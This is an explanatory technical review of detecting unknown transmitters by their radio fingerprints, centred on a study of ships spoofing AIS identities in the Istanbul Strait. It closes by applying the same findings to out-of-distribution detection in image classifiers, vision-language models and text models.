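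The ship study provides measured rates for a similar choice. Its detector, which classifies signals in runs of 50, caught 63.7% of runs from unknown ships at a 1% false-alarm rate, 74.0% at 2% and 85.3% at 5%. These figures are a best case because Abdul Razak and colleagues set the thresholds using the test data. If 1% of runs came from unknown ships, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would add about ten false alarms for each extra run caught, and raising it from 2% to 5% would add about 26. An operator willing to accept up to 20 false alarms per extra run caught would therefore choose 2%.

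Operators rarely know how common unknown sources are, and they may not be able to work it out from the number of alarms. In the first example, the system rejects 585 of 10,000 inputs, or 5.85%. It would reject just as many if there were no unknown sources and the false-alarm rate were 5.85% instead of 5%, a difference within the normal variation for 999 calibration signals. To distinguish between these cases, someone has to check a sample of the alarms.

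### After a rejection

The simplest response to a rejection is to abstain, which means giving the signal no name. A ship-tracking service can leave a gap in its records and wait for the next transmission. If the system controls access to a network, abstaining means refusing the device.

A rejected device may try again, which helps both legitimate users and intruders. If errors are independent and the system wrongly rejects 5% of a legitimate device's packets, it has a 1 in 400 chance of rejecting two in a row. But if it also wrongly accepts 10% of an intruder's packets, an intruder that sends five has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted. The network should therefore limit the number of attempts or judge the packets together. However, according to Abdul Razak and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Xing and others, which sets a separate threshold for each device using the low-power radio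 standard ZigBee, argues that decisions based on several packets carry security risks.

An operator can also have a person check the rejected signal against other evidence, such as a camera image of the ship or confirmation from a port authority. This works only if there are few enough alarms to investigate them all.

If the source keeps transmitting, the system can collect more signals before deciding, which helps when single signals are too noisy to judge. The delay matters little for a ship that will be in view for an hour, but it can matter a lot for an approaching drone.

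Finally, the operator can enrol the source as a new class. This makes sense for a new transmitter that is likely to return, but the operator first has to work out which rejected signals came from the same device.

### Grouping rejected signals into new emitters

Researchers call this task novel class discovery. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Open-world Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Augmented Semi-supervised Learning*, tested it with ten transmitters, five of them known. They labelled about 2,300 signals, a tenth of those from the known transmitters, and gave the system another 41,000 without labels.

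Their system first learns features without labels. It makes altered copies of each signal by adding noise or by cutting the signal into up to ten pieces and shuffling them, and it learns to give copies of the same signal similar features. It then places 50 reference points in the feature space and combines them into ten groups, one for each transmitter. Each signal goes to the group whose reference points fit it best. The system sorts known and new signals together, without first rejecting the unknown ones.

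It correctly assigned 85.6% of the unlabelled signals from known transmitters, 63.6% of those from new transmitters and 74.0% overall. OpenNCD, the method it builds on, correctly assigned 55.7%, 44.2% and 48.0%.

These results may be hard to reproduce in practice. Han and colleagues told the system how many transmitters there were, which an operator usually doesn't know. They also chose its settings by comparing accuracy on the new transmitters. With other values of one confidence setting, that accuracy fell as low as 48%, and an operator without labels for the new transmitters couldn't tell which value was best.

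Hazan and colleagues' system has to determine the number of new devices itself. It represents each enrolled device by one or more labelled points in feature space, called codewords, and assigns each accepted signal to the device with the nearest codeword. If a signal is too far from the areas enrolled devices occupy, the system rejects it and stores its features and unfamiliarity score. The system later groups the rejected signals using HDBSCAN, the algorithm Gunn and colleagues used to sort radar pulses, and treats each cluster as a new device with its own codewords. The network that computes the features doesn't need retraining.

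Some of the stored signals come from enrolled devices, and the system rejected them by mistake. These usually score only slightly above the threshold, so the system adds several slightly shifted copies of higher-scoring signals before clustering. This gives the higher-scoring signals more weight and makes borderline signals less likely to form their own clusters.

| Test | New devices | Correct on new devices | Correct on enrolled devices, before and after discovery |
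|---|---|---|---|
| LoRa | 5 | 81.8% | 97.9% → 95.8% |
| Wi-Fi | 7 | 90.3% | 100% → 95.3% |

Hazan and colleagues measured accuracy on new devices using signals they had kept out of the discovery step. Weighting made the largest difference in the Wi-Fi test with six new devices, where it raised accuracy from 40% to 90%. With seven, it raised accuracy only from 88% to 90.3%. Unweighted clustering did far better with seven new devices than with six, which suggests that it is unstable. Noise reduces accuracy. When the Wi-Fi signals were about 16 times as strong as the noise, the weighted system correctly identified 66.2% of signals from new devices.

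Hazan and colleagues' higher figures don't prove that their method is better than Han and colleagues', because Hazan's team used different devices and many more labels. Unknown devices were also unusually common in both studies. About half of Han and colleagues' unlabelled signals came from new transmitters. In the LoRa test, 490 of the 531 rejected signals (92%) were from unknown devices. If only 1% of inputs came from unknown devices and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 19%, and the clustering algorithm would be working mostly with false alarms.

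### When enrolment goes wrong

Scattered false alarms do little harm to clustering, because HDBSCAN can label isolated signals as noise. But a fault such as a damaged antenna may change all of a known device's rejected signals in the same way, so that they form a dense cluster. The system would then enrol the device a second time under a new name.

A more dangerous mistake is to enrol a rogue device as an authorised one. Suppose its signals have an unfamiliarity score of 5 and the threshold is 3. The system rejects them, groups them and adds them to its library of enrolled signals. The rogue's next signal is very close to these stored examples and might score 0.5, so the system accepts it. Later rounds of discovery examine only rejected signals, so they never examine the rogue again, and only outside evidence could reveal the mistake.

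The error can also affect how Hazan and colleagues' system treats other devices, because the system recalculates its threshold after each round of discovery. In the earlier made-up receiver example, a threshold of 3 gave 5% false alarms and 5% misses. If unknown devices sent 10% of the signals in the calibration data, the 95th percentile would rise to about 4, the average score of unknown devices, and the system would miss half of their signals. Abdul Razak and colleagues warn of the same danger when an operator resets a threshold using traffic that contains an attack.

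An operator can limit the damage by treating each new cluster as provisional. The system can label it "new emitter 1" without authorising it, and leave it out of the calibration data until someone confirms its identity. The operator should also keep the earlier library and threshold and record which signals produced each new class. In a codebook system, the operator can then undo a mistaken enrolment by deleting its codewords and stored signals and restoring the old threshold. Han and colleagues' method adjusts the whole network while forming groups, so deleting a mistaken group would not undo its effect on the features. The operator would have to retrain the network or restore an earlier copy.

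## A worked case: unknown ships ten days after enrolment

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their position, course and identity every 2 to 10 seconds while under way. Other ships rely on these messages to avoid collisions, and shore stations use them to follow traffic. The identity is a number called the MMSI, which the ship's transponder writes into each message. Nothing in the system authenticates this number, so anyone with a transponder or a software-defined radio can transmit under any ship's number.

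Some shipowners have good reason to lie about their ships' identities. Domballe's *Fake IDs on the high seas* describes operators who have altered, reused or invented these identities, and treats this as a growing problem for sanctions enforcement. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* reports that some ships use the permanent registration numbers of scrapped tankers, and others those of tankers still in service.

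The transponder's hardware fingerprint offers a check that doesn't depend on the message's content. Abdul Razak and colleagues tested such a check on real traffic by enrolling ships, waiting at least ten days, resetting the alarm threshold and counting both kinds of error. They knew of only one earlier open-set test on AIS, and its report described only two unknown ships.

### Recording at the Istanbul Strait

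The researchers recorded passing ships with one antenna and one small USB receiver above the Istanbul Strait, over 13 days in September 2026. They trained on 35 ships from the first session. After fixing the settings, they tested on a 30-hour window at least ten days after that session, which contained the same 35 enrolled ships and 32 unknown ones. Of these, 33 enrolled and 31 unknown ships sent enough signals to score.

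A random split would have made the test much easier. When the researchers divided the first session's signals at random, 91% of the test signals came within a minute of a training signal from the same ship. This is the same kind of leak as in Shulman's drone experiment, so the researchers treat their random-split results as an upper limit.

The message itself was another possible cue. The network received only the middle 512 samples of each signal, about a hundredth of a second. This part contains the ship's position and course, which could help to identify it, but not the MMSI. The decoded message bits alone gave an AUROC of 0.749 for rejecting unknown ships.

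To find out whether the network relied on this cue, the researchers trained it on two shorter segments of equal length, one that included position and course and one from the end of the signal, where neither appears. The AUROC was 0.891 with position and course and 0.873 without them, so they account for at most about 0.02 of it. The short segments did worse than the full 512 samples mainly because they were shorter.

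### Adding up weak evidence

The detector starts with an ordinary classifier, which the researchers trained to name the 35 ships and then left unchanged. The classifier converts each signal into 512 features, and the detector uses these to add up the signal's distances to the ten nearest stored signals from enrolled ships. The tail probability $p$ is the share of calibration signals with a larger total than the new signal. If 2% of them have a larger total, $p$ is 0.02.

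One unusual signal proves little, since 2% of genuine signals are at least that unusual. But a receiver gets many signals under the same ship's number, so the system keeps a running sum $g$ for each number:

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \log\frac{0.095}{p_t}\right)$$

The sum starts at zero. A signal with $p = 0.02$ adds 1.56, and one with $p = 0.5$ subtracts 1.66. Any signal with $p$ below 0.095 raises the sum and counts as evidence of an unknown ship, while all others count against it. The system raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, which averaged 36.6 in the main test. If every signal had a $p$ of 0.02, the sum would reach that threshold at the 24th signal. If the signals alternated between 0.02 and 0.5, the sum would never exceed 1.56.

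A single extreme signal can't trigger an alarm either. With 5,825 calibration signals, the system never sets $p$ below 1 in 5,825, so one signal adds at most 6.3. Even the strangest transmitter therefore needs at least six signals to reach the alarm threshold of 36.6.

The floor at zero matters when the transmitter changes partway through a series of signals. In the ten-day test, each genuine signal lowered the sum by 0.74 on average. Without the floor, 200 of them would leave the sum near −150, and an unknown ship, whose signals each added 2.22 on average, would have to transmit almost 70 times to bring it back to zero. Removing the floor lowered the AUROC by only 0.009 in the test, where each run had only one transmitter and the sum restarted every 50 signals.

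The method comes from *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018), in which Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang treat persistently large neighbour distances as a possible sign of an anomaly.

### How much the sum helps

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best single-signal score for detecting unknown ships, with an AUROC of 0.899 ten days or more after enrolment. Softmax, energy and VRA had AUROCs between 0.810 and 0.861. Accumulating nearest-neighbour evidence over runs of 50 signals raised the AUROC to 0.956. All figures weight each ship equally.

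A simpler detector raises an alarm at the first signal whose distance is too large. With both detectors' thresholds set to give 5% false alarms, the simpler one caught 65.9% of the runs from unknown ships, compared with 85.3% for the running sum. When it did catch a ship, it took a median of about 11 signals, compared with 17 for the running sum. At AIS reporting rates, 17 signals take between half a minute and three minutes, so the delay matters little to a shore station.

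Short runs gave most of the benefit. The AUROC was already 0.931 with runs of five signals, and doubling the run from 50 to 100 signals brought no further improvement. If every unknown ship's signals looked even slightly unusual on average, longer runs should eventually expose all the unknown ships. The levelling-off suggests that for some ships the remaining errors repeat from signal to signal, which also makes a majority vote fail.

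Accumulating signals also can't replace evidence that the network has discarded. The researchers rebuilt GLFormer, a published network for naming ships, and used its features in the same detector. With the same I/Q input as their own network, GLFormer's AUROC rose from 0.775 for single signals to 0.849 for runs. This gain of 0.074 was larger than their own network's 0.057, but GLFormer's features still separated the ships much less well.

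### Resetting the threshold

After ten days, the threshold was much less reliable, but the networks still separated known from unknown ships almost as well. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in the enrolment session gave 20.9% ten days later. Over the same period, the AUROC fell only from 0.967, measured on held-out signals from the enrolment session, to 0.956.

They therefore reset the threshold using early traffic from the new period, a step they call a refresh. They took the first quarter of the enrolled ships' signals, which arrived within 4.7 hours, and chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the runs from those signals raised an alarm. On the traffic that followed, the new threshold gave a false alarm rate of 5.3% and caught 88.8% of the runs from unknown ships. The 88.8% is slightly higher than the 85.3% above because it covers only the later traffic.

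These are averages over five networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. The false-alarm rate of individual networks ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. An operator would normally have just one network, so a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate could produce 3% or 9% instead.

Using only the first tenth of the enrolled ships' signals for the refresh gave a stricter threshold, which lowered false alarms to 2.2% and detection to 71.4%. Using the first half gave 6.4% false alarms and the same detection rate as using a quarter, so waiting longer had no clear benefit. The earlier figure of about 64% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rests on only about five false alarms.

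### Measuring drift

The running sum also provides a way to check whether the threshold needs a refresh. If genuine signals still resemble the calibration signals, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of $-\log p$ is then exactly 1, so a genuine signal changes the sum, before the floor applies, by an average of

$$\log 0.095 + \int_0^1 (-\log p)\,dp = -2.354 + 1 = -1.354$$

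With a random split of the first session, the measured average was −1.352. It moved towards zero as soon as the researchers separated training and test signals in time:

| Time between enrolment and test | Average change per genuine signal | AUROC for runs of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | −1.35 | 0.986 |
| At least half an hour | −0.87 | 0.962 |
| About five days | −0.82 | 0.935 |
| At least ten days | −0.74 | 0.956 |

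The rows use different sets of ships, and the five-day test had only nine enrolled ships, so the small differences in AUROC mean little. The change in the middle column is much clearer, and most of it happened within the first half-hour. This looks more like the loss of the advantage that a random split provides than slow ageing of the hardware.

After ten days, genuine signals lowered the sum only about half as much as calculated. A few unusual signals in a row could therefore raise it to the threshold more easily, which explains the extra false alarms. In theory, a threshold of 38.7 gives an average of more than $10^{14}$ signals between false alarms if genuine scores are independent and match the calibration scores. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 433 signals when they ran the detector continuously on enrolled ships.

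A ship under way takes between 14 and 72 minutes to send 433 signals. A station following 20 genuine ships at once would therefore get a false alarm roughly every one to four minutes. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts another automatic check, but not if someone has to investigate each one.

The drift measurement requires signals known to be genuine, because an impostor transmitting under an enrolled ship's number would also push the average towards zero. An operator cannot tell from a change in the average alone whether to refresh the threshold or look for an attacker.

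### Refreshing on contaminated traffic

A refresh relies on the same assumption, and a mistake there lasts longer. The system selects the enrolled ships' traffic by the MMSI in each message, so it would treat an impostor's signals as genuine.

The impostor's high scores would then raise the threshold, as unknown devices in the calibration data did in the earlier example. The study's refresh traffic contained no attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure the damage.

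Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that unnoticed outliers in the calibration data usually make a detector too cautious about flagging inputs, as long as the outliers tend to score higher than genuine inputs. In tests on images with 5% of the calibration data contaminated, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.4%, which would look like an improvement to an operator who watched only that number, but clean calibration data would have let the detector catch nearly twice as many outliers.

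Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs without checking them is a poor remedy, because some of them are genuine. In the same tests, doing so raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 highest-scoring inputs checked by hand and removed only the outliers. This recovered most of the lost detections and kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8%.

The same remedy could suit ships, which have far fewer runs to check. Each enrolled ship contributed 4 to 36 runs over the whole test window. An operator could check the highest-scoring runs from the refresh period against a camera or a port's records. Abdul Razak and colleagues suggest using only ships whose identity someone has confirmed in this way, or repeating the refresh later and comparing the thresholds. The comparison would miss an impostor that transmits throughout.

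### A few look-alike ships

The detector's errors came mostly from a few ships. For each unknown ship, the researchers calculated the probability that one of its runs scored higher than a run from an enrolled ship. The probability was at least 0.9 for 27 of the 31 ships. For the other four, it was 0.58, 0.64, 0.82 and 0.89.

The overall AUROC of 0.956 is the average of these 31 probabilities, so the four ships account for nearly four-fifths of the gap between that average and a perfect score. For a ship with a probability of 0.58, the detector is little better than guessing.

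Two of the four had also been the worst in a separate recording about a day earlier, so bad luck in one test window doesn't explain them. Weak reception doesn't seem to either, because an unknown ship's signal strength had almost no relation to how well the detector caught it. But all 31 unknown ships had similarly weak signals, so this doesn't show whether much better reception would help.

More signals from a look-alike would help only if they added evidence on average. To reach the threshold of 36.6 within 50 signals, a ship has to add an average of about 0.73 per signal, a third of the average for unknown ships. The detector mostly missed ships below that rate. A longer run could catch a ship that adds 0.4 per signal, but it would also allow more false alarms from genuine ships.

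By contrast, runs from one enrolled ship scored higher than runs from unknown ships in about a quarter of comparisons, so that ship would cause far more than its share of false alarms.

### An enrolled ship under another's number

The open-set test checks whether a signal came from any enrolled ship. If enrolled ship A transmits under the number of enrolled ship B, the signal still came from an enrolled ship, so the test accepts it. In the study, the test's AUROC for detecting this attack was 0.500, equal to chance, because a ship's signals get the same score whatever number they carry.

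To catch this attack, the system has to compare the signal with signals from the ship whose number it claims. The calculation stays the same, but the ten nearest neighbours and the calibration signals now come only from B. This raised the AUROC to 0.991. After a threshold refresh, the claimed-identity test caught 98.4% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4.9%.

This task is easier than rejecting unknown ships. A signal from A was typically 2.89 times as far from B's stored signals as a genuine signal from B was. A signal from an unknown ship was only 1.36 times as far from the nearest enrolled signals as an enrolled ship's signal was, because it could resemble any of the 35 enrolled ships.

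The researchers also simulated attackers who knew which enrolled ship they resembled most and claimed its number:

| Transmitter | Number it claims | AUROC, open-set test | AUROC, claimed-identity test | Caught by claimed-identity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled ship | Random enrolled ship | 0.500 | 0.991 | 98.4% |
| Enrolled ship | Most similar enrolled ship | 0.500 | 0.984 | 93.5% |
| Unknown ship | Random enrolled ship | 0.956 | 0.989 | 97.9% |
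| Unknown ship | Most similar enrolled ship | 0.956 | 0.944 | 58.0% |

In the last case, the open-set test works better, with 88.8% detection at its own refreshed threshold. The researchers recommend running both tests but didn't evaluate them together. If the two tests raised false alarms on different runs, the combined false-alarm rate would be about 10%, so an operator might need stricter thresholds for both.

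Neither test has been tried on a mixed stream, in which a ship and an impostor transmit under the same number at the same time. Something similar has happened near the study site. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) reports that at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea used identical devices to send false positions. Six of them appeared in two places at once, including one shown both near the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away.

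The study's averages allow a rough estimate of the effect on the open-set test. If an unknown transmitter sends half the signals under one number, the sum rises by about 0.74 per signal and reaches 36.6 only at about the 50th signal. If it sends a quarter or less, the genuine signals cancel its evidence and the sum does not trend upward. An impostor could therefore avoid detection by transmitting less often than the real ship.

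### Better naming, worse rejection

The researchers also trained networks in other ways to see whether any would reject unknown ships better. The network that named enrolled ships most accurately learned one reference point per ship and matched each signal to the right one. Its closed-set accuracy was 99.5%, but its AUROC for unknown ships was 0.906, compared with 0.957 for plain training on the same ships.

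Three other methods that pull a ship's signals closer together also did worse than plain training, by 0.019 to 0.041. The researchers think that tight clusters draw signals from unknown ships into the areas that enrolled ships occupy. The choice of score also seems to matter. In a related comparison, scaling all feature vectors to the same length recovered about half of the performance that the most accurate network had lost.

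Closed-set accuracy was still useful for ruling out poor networks. The two versions of GLFormer identified only 75.6% and 88.0% of signals correctly and were also the weaker detectors.

Another experiment trained the network to ignore when a signal was recorded, using the technique Yao and colleagues used to hide the receiver's identity. A mild version made almost no difference. Two stronger versions lowered the AUROC to 0.731 and 0.772, with large differences between training runs, while closed-set accuracy stayed at 99%. Many ships pass only at certain times during a two-day enrolment session, so removing information about time can also remove information about the ship. Yao and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they had recordings of every known device from both receivers.

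Simplifying the input also reduced performance. Replacing the I/Q samples with an ordinary spectrogram, which discards phase, lowered the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.800. Dividing each column by its neighbour, as the two LoRa systems described earlier do, lowered it further to 0.770, so for ships most of the loss came from the spectrogram itself. Fourteen traditional measurements of hardware flaws, used without a neural network, gave only 0.562. Only the frequency offset separated ships at all well, with an AUROC of 0.62 on its own.

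### Train on many ships, enrol few

Shortening the list of enrolled ships made unknown ones easier to reject. The AUROC was 0.956 with all 35 enrolled, 0.973 with 20 and 0.992 with 10. Each enrolled ship is one more that an unknown ship might resemble. If the chance of a close resemblance were 1% for each enrolled ship, an unknown ship would have about a 10% chance of resembling at least one of 10 ships and about a 30% chance with 35.

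This seems to conflict with the Wi-Fi experiments, in which Hanna and colleagues detected unknown transmitters better when there were more authorised ones. But in those experiments, each added authorised transmitter both gave the network another example to learn from and lengthened the list of transmitters to accept. The extra examples apparently had the stronger effect because the network started with very few. The ship experiment isolates the effect of list length, because the network had always trained on all 35 ships and only the list changed.

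In the Wi-Fi results, the same design also raised more false alarms on a new day as the number of authorised transmitters grew.

An engineer can therefore train on every available transmitter but enrol only those that the system needs to accept. In the ship study, adding eight ships to the training data without enrolling them raised the AUROC by 0.021 for single signals but by only 0.004 for runs of 50, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The evidence for enrolling only some of the training transmitters is stronger. When the researchers removed ships from the enrolment list but left the network unchanged, it rejected the removed ships at least as well as those it had never seen. An operator can thus withdraw a ship's enrolment by deleting its stored signals, without retraining the network.

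### One receiver, one strait, 13 days

All the recordings came from one receiver at one site, with the same antenna and computer. The study therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform with a different receiver, and changing receivers sharply increased errors in some of the Wi-Fi tests. The recordings also span only 13 days, so they don't show how the detector would perform in another season or after a transponder is repaired.

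The number of ships also limits the precision. Resampling the ships gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.913 to 0.989 for the main AUROC. At the lower end, the AUROC would fall short of 1 by about twice as much as measured, and a few more look-alikes would be enough to cause that.

The enrolled ships were a favourable selection, because the researchers chose them partly for their heavy traffic and strong signals. They also had to choose ships that came back, since a ship that never returns can't cause a false alarm. When they added artificial noise to the test signals, the AUROC changed little at first but fell to 0.854 once the noise was nearly as strong as the signal.

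The labels came from the MMSI in each message, which an impostor can forge. The researchers didn't check for wrong or duplicated numbers, so one of the apparent look-alikes could be an enrolled ship transmitting under a second number. In that case, the detector would have correctly classified the ship as familiar, but the test would have counted this as a miss.

Finally, every simulated impostor used its own unaltered hardware. Other researchers have shown that an attacker with suitable equipment can imitate a transmitter's fingerprint. Abdul Razak and colleagues didn't try such an attack, and a good enough imitation would pass both of their tests.

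## What this implies for monitoring AI systems

A chest X-ray classifier sold to a new hospital has much the same problem as a receiver that picks up a signal from a ship absent from its training data. Its developers trained it on images from certain hospitals and scanners, and it will give one of its usual labels to an image from anywhere else. Several studies from 2026 can be used to check which findings from emitter identification also hold for images and text.

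### Images under changed conditions

In the radio tests, a new receiver altered the signals of every device at once. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested the equivalent for photographs. They used a network trained on ImageNet and took images from five other collections as unknown. They then applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and snow, to known and unknown images alike. A damaged photograph of a known class still counted as known. The table gives the average AUROC:

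| Unfamiliarity score | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Method by Lee and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Damage changes the features of every image, so an image's distance from the training data partly reflects the damage rather than the class. The 11 detectors that rely on training data averaged 0.84 on clean images and 0.51, about chance, on damaged ones. The average for the eight detectors that don't rely on it fell only from 0.82 to 0.77. With the Mahalanobis distance, unknown images usually scored as more familiar than known ones.

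The nearest-neighbour score worked best for ships, but the receiver, antenna and site stayed the same in that case. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, nearly all the earlier detectors of both kinds scored between 0.59 and 0.68 once the images were damaged, so the photograph results don't prove that scores based on training data are always worse under changed conditions.

The method that did best in the table adapts as conditions change. It sorts each batch of incoming images into probably known and probably unknown, and averages the features of each group. It then scores new images by which average they are closer to, and updates both averages as more images arrive. It needs no labels. In the main tests, half the images in every batch were unknown, a proportion few operators will see, but Lee and colleagues report that the method still works when only 1% are unknown, provided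 that the averages are stable early on.

Like other methods that learn from their own guesses, this method can go badly wrong. The two averages sometimes get swapped, so the method includes a regular check that switches them back. Its AUROC fell to 0.68 when the researchers mixed all five unknown collections.

### A different model, a different best detector

Some newer image systems have no built-in list of classes. A vision-language model scores how well an image matches a piece of text, such as "a photo of a heron", so the operator can write the list of class names without training the model further. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for such systems on 17 sets of known images.

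None of the seven detectors was reliable on every dataset. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, each missed at least 89% of unknown images on its worst dataset. The researchers also compared five of the detectors on 13 tasks, using three vision-language models. On seven of the tasks, changing only the model changed which detector performed best, and most of these results weren't close ties.

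The cause is the same property of softmax that affects radio classifiers. One popular detector applies softmax to the match scores, so it measures only how far the best match stands out from the others. Another uses the largest match score, which measures how good the best match is. On ImageNet, the softmax detector missed 60% of unknown images and the largest-score detector missed 73%. On bird species, however, the softmax detector missed about 23% and the largest-score detector missed 2%. A photograph of an egret probably matches several bird names well, so no single name stands out, but it still matches them much better than an unrelated image does.

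De la Jara and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both kinds of evidence. They rank each image against known images by the original detector's score, by how good its best match is, and by how far that match stands out. They then use the lowest of the three ranks, so one atypical result is enough to reject the image. This reduced the softmax detector's average miss rate across the main benchmarks from 43% to 31%. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five detectors from 30 percentage points to three.

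Choosing the wrong detector then matters much less, but a system that misses three unknown images in ten still needs other checks. The researchers also advise retesting whenever the data or the model changes. An operator whose supplier updates the model automatically could have to retest often.

### Artefacts that detectors overlook

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the natural expectation that an input is easier to detect the more it differs from the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

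The researchers trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink or colour charts. Most detected the artefacts better when the artefact's colour resembled a lesion's. Nearest neighbours, for example, had an AUROC of about 0.86 for red ink but 0.70 for green, purple and black ink. The pattern also appeared when the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, so it wasn't just a peculiarity of certain photographs.

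A test with chest X-rays linked the effect to the features the network had learned. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts and trained new networks, the distance detected dark squares better.

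Artefact colours tended to differ in directions where known inputs vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. When colours changed from similar to dissimilar, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors. It fell by only 1.5 points for detectors based mainly on the network's output, but many of these were poor at detecting colour charts of any colour.

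The overlooked artefacts reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on images with black ink. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap in detection, but Anthony and colleagues needed examples of artefacts in different colours to find those directions. Developers should therefore test each kind of artefact in several colours and brightness levels.

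### Text from another domain

A language model doesn't necessarily assign low probability to text from a new source. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) used a model trained to summarise BBC news articles and tested how well several scores flagged text from elsewhere. Such text can cause serious errors. An earlier study they cite found that the typical failure on CNN articles was to write "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

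Perplexity, a common score, is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words it writes. Its AUROC was 0.42 on CNN articles, which is worse than chance. It was higher on chat conversations (0.78) and Reddit posts (0.83), both of which differ much more from BBC news than CNN articles do.

Another common approach averages the features of all the tokens (words and word fragments) in a text. This can hide differences between known and unknown texts. For example, if each known text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and each unknown text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1), both kinds of text average to (0, 0). Hofmann and colleagues propose a method that learns which tokens should count most. Its AUROC on CNN articles was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features.

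The new method's results were uneven, though. In a test on English-to-French translation, it still missed 70% of unfamiliar texts when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The previous best method missed 77%.

A high AUROC can also come from a superficial cue, as with the messages in radio signals. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested scores for separating spam from ordinary messages with a small language model. One score's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.53 when the comparison used messages of similar length, so most of its apparent success had come from length.

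In another test, Saghir measured how far tweets lay from a reference set of ordinary ones. Even with length matched, this distance had an AUROC of 0.44 for hate speech. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.64 with the same features, so they contained useful information but the distance ranked the tweets backwards. This can happen because a group's average squared distance from the reference point has two parts:

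$$\text{average squared distance} = (\text{distance of the group's centre})^2 + \text{spread around that centre}$$

Suppose ordinary tweets are centred on the reference point with a variance of 4, and hateful tweets are centred one unit away with a variance of 1. The average squared distance from the reference point is then 4 for ordinary tweets and 2 for hateful ones, so the hateful tweets usually look more typical than the ordinary ones. The same could happen with a new customer whose messages all follow one narrow template. The distance did work for spam, with an AUROC of 0.74 on held-out messages, so an operator has to test it on the kind of text it should catch.

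### Teaching a model to answer "unknown"

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain. Zhang and colleagues did this with the small language model they adapted to recognise radio waveform types. They paired each training signal with two lists of possible answers, one that included the correct type and one that didn't, for which the right answer was "unknown". This training needs only signals of known types.

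The researchers ran four tests with different numbers of the 11 types withheld:

| Types withheld | AUROC | Unknown signals missed when 95% of known ones are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 90% |

The result depended more on which types were withheld from training than on how many. With three types withheld, the model matched 99% of signals from one of them, 8PSK, to the similar type QPSK, and the AUROC for 8PSK was only 0.47. When the researchers also withheld QPSK, the AUROC for 8PSK rose to 0.90. With five types withheld, the model often misidentified one of the known types and gave its signals very low scores. Accepting 95% of known signals then required a threshold so lenient that most unknown signals passed too.

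A further experiment, with four types withheld, shows that a model can do well in the practice task and still recognise new types poorly. A version of the model that started from random settings, without language training, correctly answered "unknown" in 98% of practice cases where the right type was missing from the list. The version with language training did equally well. On new types, the AUROC was 0.58 without language training and 0.93 with it. The version without language training had apparently learned to identify the closest known type and check whether it was on the list. A developer who trains a chatbot to decline certain questions should likewise test it on kinds of question absent from that training.

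### Cope or reject?

The image studies disagree about what a detector should do when conditions change. Lee and colleagues count a damaged photograph of a known class as known, so flagging it is a false alarm. Anthony and colleagues treat a photograph of an ordinary skin lesion with ink on it as an input to reject.

Suppose a test contains 100 ordinary images, 100 images of known classes with an artefact, and 100 images of unknown classes. A detector that flags every image in the last two groups and no others is perfect by the second rule but has a false-alarm rate of 50% by the first.

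In emitter identification, whether a system should reject a signal depends on which physical device sent it. A known ship's transponder is still the same transponder in bad weather, so a system that rejects it has made a mistake. A skin lesion marked with ink is also still malignant or benign, but a classifier may no longer be able to tell which, so someone has to decide whether it should classify such images.

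The main argument for coping with changed images is that a product that rejects them all is of little use. A hospital that buys a new scanner still wants results from it, and a good classifier may handle the change well. The argument for rejecting them is that nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions, and a doctor may trust a wrong answer.

A compromise is to reject only the inputs that the model would get wrong. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *OODBench* that research has been moving in this direction, and note that a robust model may handle changes that a weaker one should reject. This approach ties rejection to actual harm, but an updated model may need a different list of acceptable inputs. The operator also needs correct answers for a sample of images to find out where the model fails.

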